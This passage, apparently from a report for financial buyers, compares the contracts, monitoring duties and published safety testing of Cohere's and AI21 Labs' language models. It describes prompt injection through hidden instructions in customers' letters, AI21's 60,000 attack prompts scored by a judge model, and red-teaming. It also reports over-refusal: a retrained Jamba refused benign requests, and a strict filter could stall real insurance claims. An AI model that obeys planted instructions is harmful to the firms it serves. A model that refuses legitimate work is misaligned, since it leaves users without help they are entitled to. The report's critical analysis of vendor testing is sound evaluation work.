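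Buyers and registries have also started to use software to check vendors' answers. Knowles (2025), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*, reported that the alliance now uses a language model to assess the quality of self-assessments in its registry. Such a program can flag vague or incomplete answers across thousands of questions, which few human reviewers would have time to read. But it cannot inspect the vendor's systems, and it might score a well-written template higher than an honest statement that a control is not yet in place.

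A buyer's best defence is to ask for something a template can't supply. For AI risk, this could be one completed assessment, with its date and the name of the model it covers, followed by a call with the engineer who did it. Few buyers can do this for 300 questions, but a bank could do it for the three or four that would decide whether it buys the model.

### What US agencies must request

US government agencies have less choice about what to ask. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies spend money and manage contracts, requires them to seek certain documents whenever they buy a large language model. This requirement comes from its memorandum of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", so its purpose is to establish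 that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, not to address security or dangerous capabilities.

In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards, which often summarise the training process, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

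This requirement is easy for most developers to meet. OMB notes that few vendors produce all three types of card, and it sets no minimum length or list of required tests. A vendor with a short public card, such as Cohere's for Command A+, could probably comply without writing anything new.

An agency that needs more may ask for the vendor's bias tests and how it ran them, accuracy scores, the types of output its filters block, and the standing instructions it gives the model. This optional list is closer to what a bank would want. Agencies may also ask about any training outside the United States and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules, which could matter for a Canadian company such as Cohere. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where possible.

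Agencies often buy through resellers, as Cohere's deal with the distributor Carahsoft is meant to allow. OMB acknowledges that the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate with the reseller. A reseller that has added its own filters or further training may have to disclose those too, if the agency asks. Agencies do not have to apply the rules to a model they obtain under a free open-source licence, although OMB wants them to check such models before use. An agency that downloaded Command A+ under its Apache licence would therefore not have to request anything from Cohere.

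The memorandum gives agencies more leverage than a questionnaire gives most private buyers. OMB tells them to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. A procurement specialist quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) said the rules also give officials backing to ask vendors harder questions about transparency and where a model came from. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory purchasing rules in May that include documentation standards and contract safeguards. Those rules also apply to the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal.

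OMB does not require agencies to publish what they collect. Much of the minimum documentation is already public, because developers put their usage policies, cards and guides online. The optional material, such as the results of bias tests, is more likely to be new, and it goes only to the agency. Anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold confidential commercial information, and a vendor that shared its test results privately would probably ask them to. The requirements lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

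## Contract terms, private deployment and customer testing

If a model harms a customer's business, the customer's rights depend mostly on its contract. Large customers negotiate theirs in private, but Cohere publishes its standard terms, and a smaller customer accepts them by using the product. Cohere makes firm promises about copyright in these terms, but almost none about what its models write.

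### Cohere's standard terms

The terms depend on how the customer gets the model. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) covers the service that Cohere hosts and customers use over the internet. Cohere (2026) has separate terms for customers who buy through another company's AI marketplace. Cohere's Client License Agreement of 20 July 2026 applies to customers who buy from a resale partner, including those who run the software on their own servers.

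| | Hosted by Cohere | Through a marketplace | Through a resale partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Cohere may do with the customer's inputs | Run the service, check compliance, improve its products and share data with other companies | Nothing, unless the customer sends data with a support request | Provide the products and check compliance |
| Explicit ban on benchmarking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual limit on what Cohere would pay | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past six months or US$500, whichever is more | Fees for the past 12 months |

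Cohere has the broadest rights over data on its hosted service. It may share customers' data with companies that can use it for their own purposes, and it does not promise to have read those companies' terms. Cohere's Enterprise Data Commitments, updated in December 2025, are more reassuring. Customers can switch off training on their data in their account settings, though the switch covers only training, and only data created after the change. Cohere deletes logged prompts and outputs after 30 days, unless it has flagged them for possible misuse or has a legal or contractual reason to keep them. Under the older Cohere agreement, the company may still keep data after the contract ends if it received that data to improve its products. A customer that depends on the 30-day limit should have it written into a signed order form.

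Cohere's customers may not submit health information to the hosted service. They also may not submit other personal information, except their own staff's business contact details, unless Cohere agrees to a separate contract.

Cohere treats customer data as confidential and promises to protect it at least as carefully as its own, but does not guarantee the security of anything sent over the internet. A customer must promptly report any suspected unauthorised use of its account. Neither this agreement nor the Cohere licence for resale customers requires Cohere to tell customers about a security incident. A customer with a data processing agreement should have a right to be told about personal data breaches, because the GDPR requires a company that handles personal data for another to report them without undue delay. That duty would not require Cohere to tell customers if it discovered that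 a new version of a model left out test results more often than the last one.

In all three documents, Cohere disclaims any promise that a model's output is accurate or that a customer can rely on it "for any purpose whatsoever". The marketplace and resale customers also accept sole responsibility for checking outputs and deciding where a person should review them. Other developers have similar terms. Anthropic's commercial terms, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, also offer the service "as is" and limit most liability to 12 months' fees. The two companies' terms differ more on data, since Anthropic may not train on customers' content and includes its data processing agreement in the contract.

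Suppose the insurer buys through a resale partner for $50,000 a year. A summary omits a test result, the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, and a court orders it to pay $400,000. Cohere would owe at most $50,000, and probably nothing, because it never promised accuracy and has excluded indirect losses. Its indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of other people's lawsuits, applies only to intellectual property claims, such as a claim that an output infringes copyright. If the patient sued Cohere, the insurer might have to pay Cohere's costs, because customers must cover outside claims when the use of an output results in "death, injury, or damage". The limit on liability in this agreement protects only Cohere.

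Audit rights also favour Cohere. It may inspect how a resale customer uses its products on ten days' notice, up to a year after the licence ends. On the hosted service, it may monitor use and ask to see the applications that customers build. Neither document gives customers a right to inspect Cohere, so they have to rely on the SOC 2 report.

### When a questionnaire answer becomes binding

The hosted and resale agreements both have an entire-agreement clause, which makes the contract replace everything the two sides said or wrote before it, including answers to a security questionnaire. If a salesperson answered in March that Cohere tests every release for prompt injection, and the insurer accepted the standard terms in April, the insurer would have trouble enforcing that answer. A court might still act on a deliberate lie, but the insurer would have to prove it.

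The simplest remedy is to attach the answers to an order form, because order forms signed by both companies become part of Cohere's hosted agreement. This works less well for customers who buy through a resale partner, since the partner signs the order form and any promise in it comes from the partner rather than Cohere.

Under AI21 Labs' *AI21 Models Terms of Service* (2024), resellers cannot make commitments on AI21's behalf, and customers agree that their purchase does not depend on any statement about future features. An answer such as "we plan to add this test next quarter" would therefore not commit AI21 to adding the test. AI21 has since stopped selling its own models, so these terms now matter mainly to customers who still use Jamba.

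Much of what enterprise customers agree with Cohere is not public. Cohere's index of legal terms lists no contract for private deployments that it sells directly. A large bank has probably negotiated notice of incidents and a higher limit on liability, but outsiders cannot check. Cohere can amend its published terms by posting a new version on its website, whereas most changes to Anthropic's terms take effect only after 30 days.

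The standard contracts also limit what customers may do with a model. Cohere requires them to follow its usage policy, which it can update at any time. AI21 Labs barred customers from using its models to give medical or financial advice, or for activities with a high risk of physical or economic harm. Unless the order specified a use, customers could use the outputs only internally and not in a live product. A customer could take these limits as a hint about where AI21 did not trust its models, but they don't include error rates.

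### Whether customers may publish what they find

Cohere's hosted terms bar customers from using the service for benchmarking or to monitor its availability, performance or functionality. Taken literally, this would stop a bank from comparing two vendors' models on the same letters, or from checking each month whether draft replies had become worse. Cohere's marketplace terms ban benchmarking but also require customers to evaluate outputs for accuracy. Cohere can hardly mean to forbid checks it requires, and the ban appears among clauses about competitors, so it is probably aimed at rivals. A careful buyer would still get written permission before a trial.

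AI21 Labs has stricter terms, which prohibit stress tests, penetration tests, vulnerability scans and competitive benchmarking of its technology. They also bar customers from publishing the results of such tests, or any other performance data, without written approval.

Cohere's hosted and resale agreements contain no clause specifically about publishing test results, but two general clauses could restrict it. The first is the confidentiality clause. In the hosted agreement, it covers information about Cohere's technology and any "analyses" of that information, and the duty to protect it never expires. A customer could argue that its own error counts fall outside the clause, which exempts information that is already public or that the customer developed independently. That argument is harder to make under the resale agreement, which treats the products themselves as confidential and makes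 an exception only for disclosures that the law requires.

The other clause forbids customers from using the products in a way that damages Cohere's reputation. If a bank published a finding that North invented figures in 4% of its reports, Cohere could claim a breach of both clauses. Cohere might well lose, but few banks would want to pay for the legal dispute.

Anthropic's use restrictions, by comparison, forbid reverse engineering and building competing products but do not mention benchmarking. Cohere's customer agreements do not stop a researcher who downloads Command A+ under its open licence from publishing test results. Cohere's restrictions matter most for products the public cannot download, such as North, and for models it has trained further for one customer. Jamba's position is less clear because AI21 Labs makes no exception to its terms of service for people who download the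 weights, so a researcher should check the licence that comes with them.

### How private deployment works

A customer's own observations matter most in private deployment, because the vendor has none. Sacra, an investment-research site that works from other sources, estimated in *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments* that private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue. Even if the true share is much lower, Cohere would be unable to observe much of its models' use.

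A typical installation has five steps:

1. The customer provides the computers. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* makes the customer responsible for managing them, with guidance from Cohere.
2. Cohere gives the customer a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a model and the software it needs to run. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the company also specifies the number and type of processors.
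3. The customer downloads the containers with the key and starts them.
4. Its engineers direct their applications to an address of their own instead of Cohere's. In Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage*, the instructions are to leave the API key blank.
5. When a new version arrives, the customer tests and installs it. Under the resale agreement, the customer alone is responsible for this testing, and the partner may stop supporting anyone more than two updates behind.

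Once the applications are running, Cohere sees no prompts or outputs, but depending on the contract it may receive figures on how often and for how long people use the software. Resale customers must also send usage reports, which leave out confidential content. From these figures Cohere could tell that the insurer's claims department used the software more than usual one week, but not how good the summaries were.

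### Monitoring without the vendor

On the hosted service, Cohere logs use and watches for misuse. Its staff may read flagged prompts and use them, with customers' identifiers removed, to evaluate how well Cohere's models detect safety problems. Prompts from private deployments do not go through this process. Cohere also offers some hosted customers "zero data retention", under which it logs no prompts or outputs. It acknowledges that this weakens its monitoring, and it requires those customers to make additional commitments about their use.

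Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, published in February 2025, makes customers responsible for monitoring private deployments. An insurer with a private deployment therefore has to keep logs, set up filters, choose someone to read the alerts, and decide who can switch the system off.

In some ways the insurer is better placed to do this than Cohere, because it knows which employees should be opening which files and can compare a summary with the original. But it sees only its own traffic. If a fraud ring sent letters containing the same hidden instructions to five insurers on the hosted service, Cohere might notice the pattern. If the five insurers used private deployments instead, each would have to discover the attack itself.

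The arrangement also weakens Cohere's estimates of risk. The Cohere framework rates the likelihood of someone using its models to write malware as low in business settings, because companies typically control how staff use their systems. In a private deployment, Cohere cannot see whether those controls exist. The framework rates discriminatory results as both likely and severe when a model summarises job applicants' CVs for hiring managers. In its example, the CVs are in the employer's private cloud. If the model runs there too, only the employer can find out how often the results are discriminatory.

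To take over the monitoring, the insurer needs more from the vendor than installation instructions:

- **Safeguards:** The vendor should list the filters that come with the containers and those that exist only on its hosted service. The framework names blocklists, classifiers, prompt-injection filters and human review as safeguards during deployment, without stating which of them a private customer gets.
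- **Known weaknesses:** The insurer needs to know which attacks succeeded in the vendor's tests, and how often, so that its staff know what to look for in the logs.
- **Tested settings:** Results obtained with the strictest of Cohere's Safety Modes, for example, do not apply to a customer who has chosen a looser one.
- **Changes in behaviour:** A private customer decides when to update, so it needs to know what a new version does better or worse, as well as which security faults it fixes.
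- **Reports from other customers:** When one customer finds a serious fault, the vendor should warn the rest.

Cohere offers customers guides to AI security and safety, and provides updated containers when a customer finds a security fault. But the resale agreement does not oblige Cohere to pass on what other customers have discovered.

The contract also does not oblige customers to report harmful outputs to Cohere. If the insurer found that the model's omissions had contributed to forty wrongly refused claims, it could correct the refusals without telling anyone outside the company. Unless a law required a report, Cohere would prepare its next version without knowing about the fault, and another insurer could repeat the mistake. The confidentiality clause gives the first insurer another reason not to report the fault. Any count of misuse that Cohere published would probably be limited to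 its hosted service.

### How customers test a model

An insurer should first check the terms of the trial. Cohere's data commitments apply only to paying customers, so they don't cover a project team using a free trial key. AI21 Labs gave customers 30 days by default to evaluate a free feature. It accepted no liability for trials, or at most ten US dollars where the law did not let it exclude liability entirely. The safest course is to remove patients' details from the files before the trial, although this may make the files slightly easier or harder to summarise.

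The team then picks files, including long and badly scanned ones, and agrees on what counts as a serious error before seeing any results. Two people should check each summary against the original, because one tired reader will miss omissions. The team should also plant hidden instructions in some files and see whether the model follows them.

Small trials can be misleading. If a model makes a serious omission in 1% of summaries, the chance that a trial of 300 files will show none is about 5% (0.99^300). A perfect score on 300 files is therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 1%, but not that it is close to zero. At 1%, an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year would have 2,000 faulty summaries. Comparing versions is even harder, because if the omission rate rose from 2% to 3%, the team would expect about nine errors in 300 files instead of six, and chance could easily produce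 that difference.

In its framework, Cohere offers to help customers with additional tests on request, but the framework doesn't name any customers that have used this help or include any results. A customer such as a bank has little reason to publish the results of such tests, and its contract may not allow it.

Even a published result might not apply to another company. AI21 Labs warns that Jamba is far more accurate on inputs that resemble its training data. Jamba officially supports nine languages, but AI21 considers it best suited to English, so an insurer in Britain could get good results from a model that performs badly for its French subsidiary. The Cohere framework gives the example of a model that refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones, a problem that a trial in one language would also miss.

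The same product can also differ between customers. Companies that use North choose which of their data sources to connect and who has access to them. They may also run it with another developer's model, in which case Cohere withdraws its indemnity. Two banks that both report on North could therefore have tested different models.

After purchase, the insurer should repeat the test on the same files for every new version and check a sample of live summaries in between. Private deployment makes this easier because the model stays the same until the customer replaces it, whereas Cohere may change its hosted interface without notice. But the customer can be left with an ageing model. CTech, Calcalist's English-language news site, reported that AI21 halted development of Jamba when it stopped selling its models. A company that still runs Jamba may have no newer version to move to when somebody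 finds a new way to attack it.

### What EU law requires of banks and insurers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes what financial companies' contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Each contract must state where the supplier will process data, how it will protect the data, and how much notice each side must give to end the agreement. The supplier must also help the customer when an incident affects the service, and cooperate with financial regulators.

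The requirements are stricter when the service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the customer's finances, operations or legal compliance. The contract must then include precise performance targets, a duty to report developments that could affect the service, and a plan for moving to another supplier. The customer and its regulator must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

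Cohere's hosted agreement falls well short of this. Either side can end the contract at any time through the website, and customers have no right to audit Cohere or to get its help with an incident. For critical functions, DORA also requires that a bank have the right to monitor its supplier's performance continuously, which is close to what Cohere's benchmarking clause forbids. A European bank would need a negotiated contract or an addendum. Cohere may well have one ready, but its public index of legal terms does not list it.

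DORA applies less clearly to private deployment. The law covers digital services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, which could include updates and support for software that a bank runs itself. The audit right would be less useful in that case, because the records of what the model wrote are already on the bank's servers.

DORA also sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong. A bank could use the required performance targets to set one, such as no more than one wrong fee in 500 draft replies. The two companies would then have to agree on which letters to test and who counts the errors.

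## What Cohere and AI21 Labs publish about their models' safety

Because the standard contracts promise little about what a model writes, a buyer has to rely on its own trial and on what the vendor has published. Cohere's main public document on model safety is a policy on how the company looks for risks and decides on releases, and it contains no test scores. AI21 Labs published scores from two sets of tests, both on Jamba 1.5, a model it replaced in March 2025.

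### How Cohere ranks risks

Cohere (2025) released its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February, partly to meet commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. It called the document a first version and promised updates, but in December 2026 its website still offered that version. The framework has five parts:

1. To identify risks, Cohere studies what its models can do and how customers use them, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
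2. To reduce risks, it applies safeguards at every stage, from recording where training data came from to filtering prompts after release.
3. For assurance, its word for evidence that the safeguards work, it runs tests, hires outside security testers and helps customers with tests of their own.
4. For transparency, it publishes documentation and invites feedback.
5. It supports outside research and contributes to industry standards. For example, academics can apply for subsidised access to its models.

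Cohere divides the risks from a model's abilities into malicious use, such as asking for help with cybercrime, and harm from ordinary use, such as a wrong answer that hurts somebody. It concentrates on harms that are likely, given what language models do well and badly, and rates four example cases. It gives discriminatory CV summaries the highest rating for likelihood. It rates insecure code medium to high for both likelihood and severity, because the code could expose a company's data. Cohere considers malware and stories about child sexual abuse unlikely where an employer controls the software, but it rates the possible harm as high or very high.

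The insurer worries most that a summary will omit a test result, which would count as harm from ordinary use. The four cases don't include this kind of omission, so the insurer can't tell how likely Cohere thinks it is.

Cohere's ranking makes sense for software that an employer controls, and the company accepts that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The ranking is harder to apply to Command A+, which Cohere released fifteen months later under a licence that lets anyone download it. Cohere's stated reason for rating malicious use as unlikely does not cover a criminal who runs the model on rented computers, with no employer to stop him. The added danger may still be small, since Command A+ is a mid-ranking model.

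### Catastrophic risks

Some developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing research without human help. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer either treats the risk as unacceptable until it has added safeguards or does not release the model. In its framework, Cohere describes this approach and declines to adopt it. Cohere bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and in its announcement it described its approach as "not focused on speculative risks".

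Cohere's main reason is the quality of the research on catastrophic risks, which it argues often lacks a clear account of how the harm would come about. For example, it criticises research on biological weapons for looking at access to information and ignoring the other steps an attacker would have to complete. It also objects that these studies do not systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. That comparison is fair to ask for, because a model that repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

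However, weak research leaves the size of a risk uncertain, and that uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the risk out of release decisions. The subject is also less speculative than it was in February 2025, since OpenAI now puts its own GPT-6.2 models at the top of its danger scale for cybersecurity. Command A+ is unlikely to be close to that level, so Cohere may lose little by not testing for it now. But Cohere doesn't say what level of ability would lead it to start, so outsiders can't predict when a future Command model would get such tests.

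### When Cohere releases a model

Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on a release to its Chief Scientist. The team that builds the models first runs a last evaluation of performance and safety. Cohere considers a model ready when the tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched, which it calls its "bright line". It also promises to investigate and mitigate any performance regression it finds before release.

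The rule is clear about who decides and what the model is compared with, and it should stop Cohere from giving up a lot of safety for speed at once. But it sets no minimum standard, so if the previous model obeyed half of the instructions that attackers hid in documents, a new model that also obeyed half would pass.

The rule also depends on the word "significant", which Cohere does not define. If Cohere ignored any drop of less than two points on a test, five versions in a row could each score 1.5 points lower than the one before, leaving the fifth 7.5 points below the original model. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would show the full drop.

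A model can also become more dangerous without doing worse on any existing test. The Decoder reported that Command A+ scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of AI agents, up from 37% for its predecessor, Command A Reasoning. On a hard programming test, the score rose from 3% to 25%. A model that can complete more tasks for a bank's employees can also complete more for a fraudster who hides instructions in a letter, so each successful attack could do more damage even if the model obeyed hidden instructions only as often as before.

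Cohere names few of the tests behind the decision. One is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in generated text, and Cohere says it publishes the results for new model versions. Another came from its own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The testers reworded safety instructions to see whether the model still followed them, and Cohere turned the resulting data into a test that it ran on later versions. This is worth testing because customers will phrase their instructions in ways Cohere did not anticipate. Cohere gives no failure rate in the framework, so a bank that relies on its own written instructions should ask for one.

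Outsiders have some part in this process. An independent firm runs a security penetration test on the model containers before each significant release. Cohere says red-teaming participants "may include" NIST, the US government's standards institute, and Humane Intelligence, an outside red-teaming organisation, but it does not state which releases they tested. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the framework and gave feedback, which is evidence about the quality of the policy but not about any model.

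### Safety Modes and Cohere's promises to publish

Customers can use Cohere's Safety Modes to set what kinds of content a model may produce. Cohere describes two modes in the framework. In "strict" mode, the model should avoid profanity, explicit content and violence, which suits an employer that gives the model to a large workforce. "Contextual" mode gives the model more freedom, and Cohere's example is a customer in education or journalism that wants answers about violent historical events.

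Strict mode could delay or damage a genuine insurance claim if the model refuses to summarise a file describing a stabbing or a sexual assault, or softens the details. Cohere calls this problem over-refusal and aims to reduce it. It also tests whether its models stick to the chosen mode, but doesn't give the results in the framework. The insurer should include some violent files in its trial and run them in both modes.

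Over-refusal also complicates the release rule. A new version that refused more harmful requests would probably also refuse more harmless ones, making it better on one measure and worse on another. Cohere does not explain how the Chief Scientist should weigh the two.

In the framework, Cohere promises to publish documentation on each of these subjects:

- what its models can do
- the results of its evaluations
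- the safety features that customers can adjust
- the models' limitations

It sets no deadline for any of this and no minimum list of tests, and it contains no commitment to publish red-teaming results or tell the public about incidents. A buyer can still use the list when reading the model card for Command A+ on Hugging Face, by looking for each item and for the BOLD results, and asking Cohere about anything they can't find.

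Cohere also presents the open release of Command A+ as a form of transparency. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* quoted the company's hope that the release would help businesses with "transparency, security, vendor dependence, and long-term sovereignty". A small bank may not have the staff to test the model itself.

### AI21's sixty rules

AI21 Labs went further than Cohere's framework in one respect, by publishing the rules it trained its models to follow. *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI* lists 60 of these rules, which AI21 calls tenets, grouped under four AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Each tenet requires the model to reject a type of request, such as for content that is racist, fraudulent or "deceptive or inaccurate", or that makes the model appear to be human.

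Some of the tenets would cause problems for a health insurer if the model applied them literally. One requires it to reject requests for content that contains personal, private or confidential information, and another covers content that "categorizes people by physical or mental ability". A summary of a disability claim has to include both kinds of content. AI21 expected customers to adapt the rules and provided a system instruction, a block of text that goes in front of every prompt, for them to edit.

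AI21 tested the rules in four steps:

1. It prepared 1,000 attack prompts for each tenet, 60,000 in all, which tried to talk the model into breaking that rule.
2. The model either refused or gave an answer.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, rated each answer from 1 (no violation) to 10 (an extreme violation).
4. AI21 used answers that followed the rules as good examples in further training. People reviewed the answers that broke them, and AI21 used those as bad examples.

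AI21 Labs aimed for an average score of 6 or lower after training and 5 or lower with the system instruction. After training, Jamba 1.5 Large averaged 5.906 and the smaller Jamba 1.5 Mini 5.449, so both met the first target. With the system instruction, they averaged 5.062 and 5.070, narrowly missing the second. Jamba 1.5 Large did worst on the transparency rules, such as not posing as a human, where it averaged 5.671 with the instruction.

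These averages are hard to interpret. A model that scored 5 on every prompt would have the same average as one that scored 1 on half of them and 9 on the other half, but a bank would much prefer the first. AI21 also described 5 as its maximum target for a response, so an average of 5.062 means some responses exceeded it. At least about 740 of the 60,000 responses (1.2%) must have done so, because that is how many it would take if each of them scored 10, an extreme violation, and all the others scored exactly 5.

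A response with a middling score can be fairly harmless, however. One of AI21's attack prompts, written in mock-Shakespearean English, invited the model to boast that it was superior to humans. The model agreed that it processed data faster but gave a long list of its limitations, and the judge scored the response a 5. A response that claimed knowledge "surpassing human understanding" got a 10.

A more serious weakness of the method is that a language model did the scoring. Judge models can misread a tenet or favour certain phrasings, and AI21 reports no comparison between the judge's ratings and people's. In the example AI21 printed, the judge received the response and the tenet but not the request that produced the response. A customer who wanted to reuse the test would first have to rate a sample of answers by hand to check the judge's ratings.

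### AI21's answers to the OECD

The OECD also runs a public reporting scheme for AI developers, based on a G7 code of conduct. Companies volunteer to answer a long list of questions, and the OECD posts the answers online, which is rare for a safety questionnaire. AI21 had joined the OECD task force that helped develop a way to monitor the code, and AI21's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on 20 March.

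Some of AI21's answers are specific. It used three public benchmarks, RealToxicity, ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, alongside its tenets. It hired testers instead of running a programme that paid outsiders to report faults, and a team logged reported issues. When it collected training data, it excluded websites whose robots files, which give instructions to automated visitors, indicated copyrighted or personal material. AI21 also said it was working on ways to label generated content, but withheld the details because publishing them could make the technique less effective.

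It wrote that accountability is shown "primarily through transparency and engagement with customers, regulators and independent third parties", and cited its top score in Stanford's Transparency Index as evidence. But many of its answers are general, and it repeats several passages across questions. One passage about publishing research appears under five questions with small changes.

| What the OECD asked | What AI21 answered |
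|---|---|
| Which test results do your public documents include, and how often do you update them? | It publishes research on its website and in public forums |
| Do you report incidents publicly? | The same passage, plus its transparency score |
| When does testing take place in a secure environment? | A list of development stages, word for word the same as its answer on how it addresses risks |
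| How do you protect model weights, how often do you review security, and do you have a programme to detect insider threats? | One general answer, which mentions close work with its cloud partners |
| What research are you doing to increase the social and environmental benefits of AI? | A description of its tenets and attack prompts |

The answer about incidents matters most to a customer, but readers can't tell from AI21's answer whether it had ever disclosed one. It would have been informative for AI21 to say that it had no incidents, or that it reported them only to the customers involved. AI21 mentioned regular audits of "insider usage" under a separate question, so readers have to combine its answers to learn how it handles insider threats.

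AI21 also told the OECD that it hired outside firms to evaluate its models, but it didn't name them or give any results. It also said it created thousands of attack prompts for each tenet, while in its earlier code of conduct paper it gave the number as one thousand. The difference may be due to loose wording or a later expansion of the test, but the insurer would have to ask AI21 which.

### The Jamba 1.5a tests

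A month later, AI21 published more detailed results. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025) describes an attempt to make Jamba 1.5 Mini safer with further training. AI21 worked with Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety testing and training. Shanen Boettcher was AI21's chief AI policy officer.

Enkrypt first attacked the model to find its weaknesses. It then generated 690 prompts aimed at them, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and combined these with its own general collection of more than 50,000. It trained the model with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. In the two examples Boettcher prints, the preferred answer is a short refusal.

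Enkrypt tested the model before and after in five categories. The table also gives Enkrypt's scores for three other companies' models, including Aya 23 8B, a small Cohere model. Lower scores are better.

| Category | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Cohere's Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 61.67 | 14.44 | 12.78 | 39.44 | 58.89 |
| Bias | 87.86 | 81.65 | 87.08 | 86.3 | 90.44 |
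| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | 14 | 10.33 | 7.33 | 8 | 9.17 |
| Toxicity | 13.64 | 2.73 | 0.55 | 2 | 13.36 |
| Insecure code | 78.67 | 49.78 | 46.67 | 24.44 | 80.44 |

The training cut the scores for harmful requests and toxicity by about 77% and 80%. The bias score fell by only 7%, which should concern an employer that screens CVs, and every model in the table did badly on bias. Boettcher concluded that Jamba 1.5a beat GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku for safe business use, because it ranked 11th on Enkrypt's leaderboard and they ranked 47th and 21st. But in the table, Claude 3 Haiku scores better than Jamba 1.5a in four of the five categories, and GPT-4o mini does in three. A buyer who cared mostly about insecure code would choose GPT-4o mini.

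The biggest problem is that one company, Enkrypt, found the weaknesses, produced the training data, trained the model, ran all the tests and published the ranking. It sells this kind of work, so a dramatic improvement was good advertising. Boettcher also does not say whether Enkrypt kept its test prompts separate from its training prompts. If they overlapped, the model could have learned to refuse those particular prompts without becoming much safer in general. AI21 did publish the retrained model and the data set made for Jamba, so other researchers can run different tests on the same model.

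AI21 also reported a drawback: the retrained model refused more often on Arena Hard, a test of general ability. Complete refusals rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. Including partial refusals, where the model gives a general answer with a disclaimer, the total rose from 3% to 10.2%. The refused requests included one for the steps to make hydrochloric acid and one asking how a user of a Linux server could steal another user's password, which a bank's security staff might want to know to prevent such thefts.

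Boettcher attributes a small fall in the Arena Hard score, from 43.4 to 42.9, to these refusals, and stresses that they did not affect the model's underlying ability. The fall is too small to support any explanation. Microsoft's *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Mini*, a page in its catalogue of AI models, lists 46.1 for the original model on the same test. That is 2.7 points above Boettcher's figure for the same model, a difference more than five times the size of the fall. The refusal rates are better evidence of the change.

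AI21 had already released Jamba 1.6 on 6 March 2025, and it gave 6 May as the date when it would withdraw both versions of Jamba 1.5 from its own service. Customers could not assume that the April paper's results also applied to Jamba 1.6.

### The Jamba documentation in 2026

In late May 2026, a week after AI21 Labs announced the end of model sales, its main documentation page for Jamba covered Jamba Large 1.7, Jamba2 Mini and Jamba2 3B. The page listed the models' sizes, languages, versions and withdrawal dates, along with AI21's certificates. It gave no safety scores for the 60 tenets or Enkrypt's five categories, and it had a single list of limitations for the whole family.

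Parts of the list seem to be left over from an older model. AI21 gives the models' knowledge cut-off as 22 August 2024, but under the limitations it says that it trained Jamba on a data set created in March 2024. Microsoft gives 5 March 2024 as the cut-off for Jamba 1.5 Mini, so AI21 probably copied the paragraph from its earlier documentation. If so, the warnings about bias and inconsistent answers may also describe Jamba 1.5 better than the models that replaced it.

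The 2026 version of AI21's *Jamba-1.5 models* page omits at least one safeguard described in the January 2025 version. In the earlier version, AI21 wrote that it worked with customers to review their applications and had systems to revoke access if necessary. AI21 may have continued the reviews without mentioning them, but a customer reading the newer page would not know to ask for a review.

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found similar gaps in its assessment of Jamba2. The weights were online and the model card had some relevant information, but the index found no data sheet describing the training data, no training code and no peer-reviewed paper. AI21 had announced the model in a blog post. Jamba2 is the newest generation, so the public knows least about the safety of the Jamba models that customers are most likely to keep using.

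### A side-by-side comparison

The table sets these documents beside OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, both from autumn 2026.

| Document | Safety tests named | Method given | Scores given | Outside tester named | Release decision explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's framework | BOLD, red-teaming, penetration tests | In outline | No | NIST and Humane Intelligence, as possible red-teamers | Yes, no significant regressions |
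| AI21's code of conduct paper | 60,000 attack prompts | Yes, with a sample of the judge's instructions | Yes, as averages | No | No, only target averages |
| AI21's reply to the OECD | Attack prompts and three benchmarks | In outline | No | No, only "third-party testing firms" | No |
| Boettcher's Jamba 1.5a paper | Five categories | In detail for the training, in outline for the tests | Yes | Enkrypt AI, which also trained the model | No |
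| AI21 Labs' Jamba page, 2026 | None | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, dangerous capabilities and others | Yes | Yes, with comparisons to earlier models | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Ratings for dangerous capabilities, and a chapter on safeguards |

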